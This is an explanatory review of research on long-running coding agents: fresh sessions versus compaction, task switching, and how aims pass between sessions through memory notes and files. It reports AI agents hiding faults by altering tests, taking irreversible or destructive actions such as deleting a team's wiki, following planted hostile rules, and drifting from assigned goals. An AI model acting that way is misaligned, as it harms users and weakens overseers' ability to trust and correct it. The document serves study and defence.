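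The fresh sessions had some help they wouldn't normally get. The long session had saved a spare copy of the reference program outside the project folder, but the handover included only the folder. In 4 of 11 handovers, including some to teams of agents, the new session's first build overwrote its only copy, leaving nothing to compare its program with. The researchers restored the spare copy and repeated those runs. In ordinary use, a fresh session could lose something this important unless the previous one had left a note about it.

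### How the resumed session got stuck on delta

By the handover, most of GPT-6.1 Sol's own checks on delta matched the reference program. The agent's context listed one open item, syntax highlighting (colouring code according to the rules of its language). The agent had stored the reference program's highlighted output for many languages and colour themes.

In the next hour, the resumed session made 55 comparisons with the reference program, 52 of which replayed these stored outputs. It changed seven functions, almost all in the highlighter. Only one of the 173 failing hidden tests concerned language highlighting, and at the end of the hour the program passed the same tests as before.

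The two fresh sessions read the implementation notes and the manual, then wrote new scripts to compare command-line options, kinds of file differences and display styles. In their first hour, the first covered 37 features and the second covered 22, while the resumed session covered 6. The first fresh session changed 23 functions and added 19 tests, and the second changed 26 functions and added 48 tests. One group of 19 tests was for a single option, `--show-themes`.

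None of the sessions knew which hidden tests were failing, so highlighting was a reasonable target for an agent that had found nothing else wrong. The fresh sessions seem to have benefited from not having already concluded that the rest of the program was correct. They checked parts that the old session treated as finished. Repeating earlier work is usually considered a drawback of starting fresh, but here it uncovered errors in some of those parts.

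Compaction didn't cause the problem. The resumed session compacted its conversation two and a half minutes after the restart, but in the three hours before that, 34 of its 83 comparisons were already about highlighting.

GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck on the same task in a similar way. After six hours, its program gave the right output for all 34 examples supplied with the task, and the agent began testing inputs it made up. It later wrote a generator that produced 500 random cases in eight mock languages. In the last six hours of the 20-hour session, 79% of its rounds of editing and testing dealt with such cases. Each round added an average of 0.006 passing hidden tests, compared with 0.69 in the first six hours. Meanwhile, the agent almost never tested features such as navigation, where many of the failures were.

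That session compacted its conversation 15 times, and every summary contained an exact pointer to the generated case the agent was working on. These summaries let the agent carry on with its current work, as they should, but a good summary also prolongs work that is no longer useful.

### What a fresh start doesn't remove

The fresh sessions helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less on delta than they helped GPT-6.1 Sol, although both models had narrowed their work. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the structure of the code also limits what a fresh session can do. GPT-5.6 Sol had written its whole program, 7,728 lines, in one file. When a main agent divided the same task among a team of subagents from the start, the team wrote 22 files with simpler functions. At equal cost, every single-agent run ended 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team, whether or not it kept its conversation.

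Clearing the conversation does not change a large file where many features share the same functions. A change for one feature can easily break another, and an agent that only fixes differences has little reason to reorganize the file. A new team of agents also had trouble with it. In one run, the main agent merged a subagent's changes into the file but left unresolved conflict markers in the code, and the program no longer compiled.

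But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol had also put 89% of its code for delta in one file, and on that project the fresh sessions did about as well as a team at the same cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's code for lightningcss was also in one file, yet the single agent and the team did about equally well. Testing the explanation would require splitting the file without changing what the program does, then running the same chain of fresh sessions on both versions.

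The researchers also gave new sessions code that teams had written. On solar, a main agent had added two checks that wrongly rejected valid programs, then retested only with stored one-line examples, which never triggered the fault. All four new sessions wrote longer examples, ran into the first faulty check within 4 to 38 minutes and corrected it. The two single agents among them raised the number of passing tests from 910 to 1,092 and 1,065. On delta, where the team's code already passed 868 of 949 tests, two new single agents ended with 869 and 868. The researchers had no resumed sessions to compare with these handovers, but the results suggest that a fresh start helps most when the previous session overlooked something that new checks can reveal.

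Lyu and colleagues tested fresh sessions only in Codex, on three tasks that they didn't select at random. They chose delta because the single agent had scored lowest on it and subagents had helped most, so its results probably overstate the typical effect. They ran only continuous sessions in Claude Code, where Opus 5.5 stayed at 74.8% on delta for almost five hours. After receiving a message to continue, it made a three-line fix and gained 3.6 points. A stalled session can therefore also start improving again without losing its conversation.

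### Clearing the conversation in optimization tasks

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found a similar effect in tasks where the agent repeatedly changes a program and receives a score after each attempt. They took an agent that had stopped improving on a programming-contest problem and let it make 30 more attempts. Its best score rose by 1.6% on average over three runs when it kept its conversation, and by 4.5% when it started fresh from its best program. Starting fresh also cost about half as much, because each attempt carried less text.

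Agents in long sessions made smaller and smaller changes. In this experiment, including its versions with several agents, the median change was 6 lines when sessions continued and 40 lines after a fresh start. On another task, speeding up code for a simulated processor, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, and in nearly all of those turns they said no further progress was possible. One agent said this when its program took 1,710 cycles, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team that restarted periodically reached 1,077.

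This looks like Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early, but these agents stopped because they had given up on the problem, not because they expected to run out of context. Later models may therefore still benefit from a reset, even though context anxiety disappeared in Opus 4.5.

Tan and colleagues also deleted the earlier programs and their scores at each restart, so their result reflects the loss of both the conversation and those files. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) kept the files and cleared only the conversation. Over 11 tasks, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.55 with clearing and 0.45 without it. It rose to 0.71 when the researchers also started several fresh sessions from the same files and continued from the best one.

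Both experiments suit fresh starts unusually well because the best program contains most of the progress, and a score shows immediately whether a new idea works. In an ordinary project, the conversation may contain a user's decisions, which a later session can't recover by trying things out.

### What compaction can lose

Compaction keeps some of that information, and when it works well, performance drops only slightly. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports a method that preserved coding agents' results on several benchmarks while cutting the cost of rereading earlier text by up to 90%. The paper compared the method with agents that kept the full conversation, so it doesn't show whether a fresh session would have done better than either.

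When compaction fails, the agent can lose track of its own work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a wrong setting for summary length caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The agents received only a short fragment of their history, so they repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a disadvantage even without such a fault, in agents that make a series of business decisions rather than write code. The success rate fell as tasks required more steps, and it fell faster when the researchers compressed the context. Adding irrelevant text to the context didn't make the decline steeper. This suggests that the number of dependent steps was the main difficulty, and that the agents needed some of the information that compression removed.

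The coding experiments may have turned out differently because a program on disk contains the results of earlier steps. An agent in a fresh session can run the program, read it and compare it with a reference.

### Breaking work that was already finished

An agent that continues the same conversation should at least remember which parts of a project work, and so be less likely to break them. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts how often working parts break in 112 long tasks, each made up of smaller units with their own tests. Once a unit passes, its tests must keep passing, and the benchmark records an event whenever any of them begin to fail.

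Such events occurred both when agents continued the same session and when they started fresh. Codex's Goal Mode, which keeps one objective going in the same session, averaged 0.34 per run, and Claude Code's equivalent averaged 0.13. The Ralph loop, which starts a fresh session each time, averaged 0.17.

The figures can't show which approach is safer, because the runs used different models, and the model can make a large difference. In the long single-agent sessions of Lyu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol temporarily broke five or more working tests 0.27 times per hour, compared with 0.05 times for GPT-6.1 Sol. The Ralph loop also completed only 7.8% of its tasks, compared with 17.6% for Claude Code's goal mode and 20.6% for Codex's, so it had less finished work to break.

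### Several unfinished tasks in one conversation

Users often start a second request in the same conversation before the first is finished, which adds material unrelated to the current task. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance.

The benchmark has 200 tasks from 19 Python projects, each divided into several requests based on the project's real development history. In the uninterrupted version, the agent receives these requests one after another. In the switched version, it also works on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between requests. Every task has its own copy of the repository, so the agent finds the code as it left it, but the conversation also includes the work on the other tasks.

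All seven agents solved fewer tasks in the switched version. The average drop was 11.5 percentage points, ranging from 6.0 for GLM-5.3 to 15.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. The drop was larger when the other tasks involved different folders of the project (14.9 points) than when they involved the same ones (8.1 points). The agents may have learned something reusable from working on nearby code, although the two groups also contained different tasks.

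Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks. In one session on the Moto project, the agent planned to submit changes from several copies of the repository when it should have submitted only one task's changes. Other agents lost track of their progress. On the Click project, an agent added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unfinished.

The extra conversation also increased token use. After the interruptions, the agents used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens on the remaining requests of the original task as on the entire task without interruptions.

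Chang and colleagues then tried to repair the conversation without clearing it. A filter showed the agent mainly the messages that belonged to the current task. Another version also kept a short note of each task's goal, progress and remaining work. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Uninterrupted | Switched | Switched, with filter | Switched, with filter and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
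| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |

The filter alone recovered most of the loss for DeepSeek and more than half of it for GLM. With the notes added, both models did about as well as they had without interruptions. Neither the filter nor the notes made much difference when there was only one task, so the benefit came mainly from separating the tasks.

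Time limits may have caused part of the original drop. An agent that ran out of time on a request could continue, but only three times per session, and the switched sessions contained many more requests. The filter could have helped with this too, since a shorter prompt takes less time to process.

A filtered conversation with a progress note is close to what a fresh session gets from a written handover. Chang and colleagues didn't directly test a setup in which each task gets its own session and only a note about its progress. Such a test would show whether the selected messages help once the agent has the note and the code.

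## Whether an aim carries over when no session remembers it

A long chain of fresh sessions can appear to follow one purpose because each session gets that purpose from its prompt. This may be what happened with Carlini's C compiler, which took nearly 2,000 sessions. No session had the conversation of any other, but all of them received the same prompt, as sessions in a Ralph loop do, so the purpose need not have passed from one session to the next.

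An aim here is whatever determines which tasks an agent chooses in a session and when it treats the project as finished. Agents readily copy conventions, such as writing identifiers as text, but conventions only affect how an agent does a task it already has.

### Where an aim could be stored

The most obvious place to keep an aim between sessions is the prompt that starts each one. An instruction file works in nearly the same way, but it stays in the repository, where agents can edit it. A task list can convey an aim without stating it. For example, a list of 200 unfinished features of a chat program shows what someone wants to build. Unfinished code and failing tests do this less directly, as when a half-built payment page suggests that the shop should take payments. An aim can also come from the model's training, since a model that habitually favours security may add security work to any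 project.

AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents work towards goals set by its organisers, stores the current goal separately from each agent's memory file. Each session starts from a prompt that contains both, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. When the organisers announced a new goal in May 2026, they told the agents they could note in their memory that the previous goal was done, as AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) shows. The organisers could change the goal themselves, but they left the memory files to the agents.

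A model's habits are harder to separate from the effects of its memory files. In December 2025, the organisers told the agents to choose their own goals. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the agents first wrote long reports on supposed computer bugs, most of which were the agents' own mistakes. This could have been a habit of the models, but the agents' memory files may also have contained earlier bug reports.

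### Telling the stores apart

An experimenter could separate these sources using, for example, two copies of a web shop's repository. In one, earlier sessions worked on making the shop faster and left a half-built cache, failing speed tests and progress notes. In the other, they worked on making it usable for blind customers and left similar traces. The experimenter would run 50 fresh sessions for each combination of prompt and repository and count how many begin by working on speed.

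| Prompt | Repository with speed work | Repository with accessibility work |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue the project" | 44 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| "Make the shop faster" | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| "Make the shop accessible" | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Changing the repository shifts the choice by 76 percentage points with the open prompt, but by only 6 or 8 points with the specific prompts. In the first repository, changing the prompt from speed to accessibility shifts the choice by 92 points. In this made-up project, the agent takes its aim from the files unless someone states a different one.

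A further copy with no trace of either aim would show how much of the first row comes from the model's own preference.

Finding out which files matter takes more runs. Suppose the experimenter deletes the progress notes from the first repository and 41 of 50 sessions still work on speed. The notes could still matter, because the failing tests may convey the same aim when the notes are gone. To test whether the notes are enough by themselves, the experimenter could run sessions on another copy that keeps the notes but removes the tests and the cache.

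### Two readings of a chain of sessions

On one reading, the repository works as memory. A session that finds a half-built cache and failing speed tests can continue the speed work without a record of why it began, so clearing the conversation doesn't reset the project's direction. The files don't have to be written for this purpose. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), agents trying to reach a goal in simulated environments left traces of their movements that guided their later behaviour, although their objective gave them no reason to record anything.

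On the other reading, people supply the aim each time, and the agent learns only the means from the files. Zhu and colleagues' agents took the format of their code from the repository, but the researchers asked for the new endpoint. Even "continue the project" tells the agent to adopt whatever purpose it infers from the files. Aims that exist only in a conversation can also be lost when it ends. GPT-6.1 Sol's fixation on syntax highlighting, for example, did not appear in the fresh sessions.

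The two readings differ most clearly when the prompt doesn't ask the session to continue anything. If an agent is told only to commit some files but also pursues an earlier session's aim, it must have got that aim from what the earlier session left behind.

### An aim passed on in a note

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an aim carries over by running sessions in pairs. A system prompt gave the first agent a harmful or unwanted aim that it could not yet carry out. The second agent had a neutral prompt and an unrelated task. From the first session, it received only the agent's memory notes, which the harness loaded automatically. In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent had the aim of deleting a team's wiki folder but no tool for deleting files, so it left a note. The second agent, asked only to commit some changes, found the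 folder and deleted the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

Across ten models, the second agent carried out the inherited aim in 58% of runs, from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never pursued that aim when both agents had neutral prompts. The tasks and tools were the same, so neither the model's habits nor the second agent's prompt can explain the result.

The 58% doesn't show how common this would be in ordinary use. The researchers searched automatically for the system prompts that worked best, and some of these told the first agent to record its aim for later sessions. When the prompt described only the agent's values, the rate fell to 18%.

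A note could still influence an agent many sessions later. The researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent's session and the second's, and in eight of the ten cases these added a lot of text to the memory. In five of those eight, the second agent still acted on the note about as often as before. In two others, an agent in one of the added sessions recognized the note as suspicious, and in one the effect faded as other notes piled up. Agents in the added sessions couldn't delete anything, however, whereas agents on real projects often rewrite their notes.

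Rewriting a note can lose information. In the simulated worlds of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent did after about four lives, mostly because each agent wrote its note from the previous one. The lost information was knowledge about the world, but an aim could fade in the same way if each session restates it in its own words.

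How the note reaches the next session also matters. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, the first agent wrote its aim to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. The second agent carried out the aim in only 11% of runs, mainly because it had to find and open the file. With the memory tool, the same combinations of model and scenario had a rate of 71%. A harness that tells every session to read the progress notes would largely remove this obstacle, though the researchers didn't test one.

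Agents have also handed over work in this way outside such experiments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, according to a Redwood Research investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another shared messages and files in July 2026. The article also reports that one agent, running low on computing budget, passed its accumulated work to a fresh successor, which went on assigning jobs.

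### When one request becomes a standing rule

Notes can also turn a harmless request into a lasting aim. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and write notes for later sessions. In some runs, the user asked the agent to prioritize speed "here". Of the 575 resulting notes, only 32 limited the request to that task. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes made speed a standing goal.

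In other runs, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The researchers then gave new sessions the notes from those runs and simulated tasks with much more at stake, such as changing a payment configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible actions without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of these sessions, and Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, both models did so less than 1% of the time.

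Liang and colleagues express the problem with sets. If H is the original session and m is the note, sc(H) contains the situations where the lesson from that session is justified, and sc(m) contains those the note covers. The note is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

that is, if it covers any situation that the original session doesn't justify. Permission to delete a to-do file without asking doesn't extend to a payment, but a note saying "do not ask for confirmation" covers both. An agent can also apply a note too widely even when the note states its limits correctly.

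A similar effect appeared with failing tests. Over ten sessions, an agent repaired outdated tests for correct code and kept a note on how to do it. It then faced the opposite situation, where the test was correct but the code was faulty and read-only, so it should have left the test alone and reported the problem. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. In 33 of 60 runs, agents with notes changed the test so that it no longer caught this fault, compared with none of 15 runs without memory.

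Across all 50 such cases, Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of runs when given its own notes, 3% without memory and 1% when given full transcripts of the earlier repairs. For this model, condensing the experience into a rule caused the harm, since transcripts of the same repairs did not have that effect. The other models also hid more faults with notes than with transcripts.

The researchers chose later tasks that the notes didn't fit, so these rates don't measure how often notes mislead agents in practice. But the experiment does show that when a person supplies an aim for one small job, the agent's note can extend it to jobs the person never mentioned. Neither reading fully covers this possibility.

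### When the files pull against a stated aim

In the web-shop example, a specific prompt nearly always overrode the repository. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this with opposite instructions on the same code in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. In one project, AGENTS.md contained an instruction either to anonymize user records or to keep them identifiable. Some versions of the code also had comments in favor of doing the opposite. Each of three models did 12 tasks in a row, ten times per condition.

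Without the comments, GPT-5 mini almost never broke either rule. With comments in favour of privacy, it broke the rule to keep records identifiable in nearly every run by the end. Comments against privacy had almost no effect. In another project, comments about security led it to break an efficiency rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. The comments thus changed behaviour mainly when they agreed with what the model already favoured. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because the comments' clearest effect was to make it less careful about privacy.

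These results differ from those of Xu and Wu, whose agents usually followed the instruction file over the code. In Xu and Wu's projects the code only showed another convention, whereas these comments were written arguments, and some looked like legal notices. An agent could reasonably have taken them for newer instructions. The violations also tended to increase as the conversation grew, so starting a fresh session for each task might have reduced them, although the comments would still have been in the files.

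An agent can also follow an earlier agent's behaviour instead of its stated aim. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation in which messages pressed them to depart from their assigned goal. Newer models working alone almost always kept to the goal for 30 steps. When they took over a conversation in which GPT-4o mini, an older model, had already drifted, several drifted in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced the simulation, found that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of earlier behaviour, and less because the original instruction is far back in the conversation.

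In a further test, Menon and colleagues kept an agent's history but changed the goal in its system prompt from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old one, while Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched.

A fresh coding session doesn't inherit a conversation, so most of this drift wouldn't affect it. But in one failure with a closer parallel in software, several models that took over after a change of goal invested new money correctly but kept the stocks their predecessor had bought for the old goal. A coding session might similarly write new code for its current aim and leave old code that works against it. In the study's other simulation, where agents prioritized patients in an emergency room, most models recovered better, perhaps because the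 task was simpler.

### False and hostile notes across sessions

In *The Memory Trap*, the agents wrote the misleading notes themselves. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) instead planted hostile rules in the files that agents read, then ran several sessions on the same workspace. One rule was an instruction to write code that would expose a private key. They ran ten trials per model, with a harmless session between the two coding sessions.

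| Model | Followed in first coding session | Followed in second | Rule still in the files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Gadgil and colleagues think Haiku became less cautious because the first session had already written such code, which made the rule look normal. If so, the code had begun to reinforce the note. But the rule was still present, and with ten trials the increase could be partly chance. In another set of trials, Haiku had followed the same rule in 80% of first sessions.

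Other evidence suggests that agents can pick up rule-breaking from work they see. In the 17 experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents cheated far more often if they saw a teammate's accepted cheat than if they worked alone. However, the agents that saw cheating were working in teams, not as successive sessions on one repository.

Opus refused to follow the rule every time but never removed it, so a later session with a weaker model could still follow it. Another planted rule was about installing an unsafe version of a program. GPT-5.2 didn't run the installation, but it moved the rule from an optional notes file to AGENTS.md, where every later session would receive it.

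Hostile text doesn't always have a measurable effect. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, wrote instruction files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points across three combinations of agent and model, with no consistent direction. Each agent attempted at most 36 tasks, once each per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The advice in the files was also general, whereas the rule that Haiku followed specified the code to write.

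### Consequences for oversight

People can read a repository's files, compare versions and restore an old one, so an aim stored there is easier to inspect and reverse than one stored in a model's weights or in the encrypted item that Codex CLI adds when it compacts a conversation. But nothing in a file marks which lines will influence a later session.

Checking notes as agents write them is only partly effective. When Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note and block those that looked hostile, the share of runs in which the second agent carried out the aim fell from 58% to 27%. The check worked better for clearly harmful aims (48% to 14%) than for aims wrong only in context (68% to 40%), because notes about the second kind can look like ordinary policies. Liang and colleagues rated how broad each permission note was, but the ratings didn't consistently predict how often agents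 took unsafe actions.

Agents don't reliably mention the instruction file in their final reports. In the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Claude Code mentioned it in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, run with two other models, almost never did, though it mentioned the file much more often in its reasoning. In 18 sessions, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but only four of the final messages named it, and some of the resulting code was still insecure.

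A more direct check is to run the same tasks with and without a suspect line. This can be cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's experiment on old rules cost $3.55. But the tasks have to include situations where the line could affect what the agent does. In Das and colleagues' experiment, second agents attempted the inherited action in 72% of runs when there was a suitable opportunity, but in only 32% when there wasn't. Das and colleagues therefore also suggest checking, just before the agent acts, whether the current task justifies the action.

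Undoing a note's influence is harder than deleting the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that coding agents work on version-controlled files, but their memory systems don't use version control. Claude Code's memory store, for example, is outside the repository, so reverting a commit leaves the notes unchanged. Git also doesn't record which notes a session had loaded when it made a commit, which makes it hard to find the code a bad note affected.

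In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record didn't reduce how often a running agent revealed the record's contents, because they survived in summaries, plans and caches. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested also removing everything derived from a record, but this works fully only if the system has tracked every copy and summary. Both studies concern information, which is easier to search for than an aim. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that once an agent has written output to shared files, editing its memory no longer reaches everything it has influenced.

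In 30 of the 33 runs in *The Memory Trap* where agents hid the fault, the altered permission test required that an unknown user be allowed to delete data. Deleting the agent's note wouldn't change that test. If a later session corrected the permission check, the test would fail, and the agent might mistake the correction for an error.
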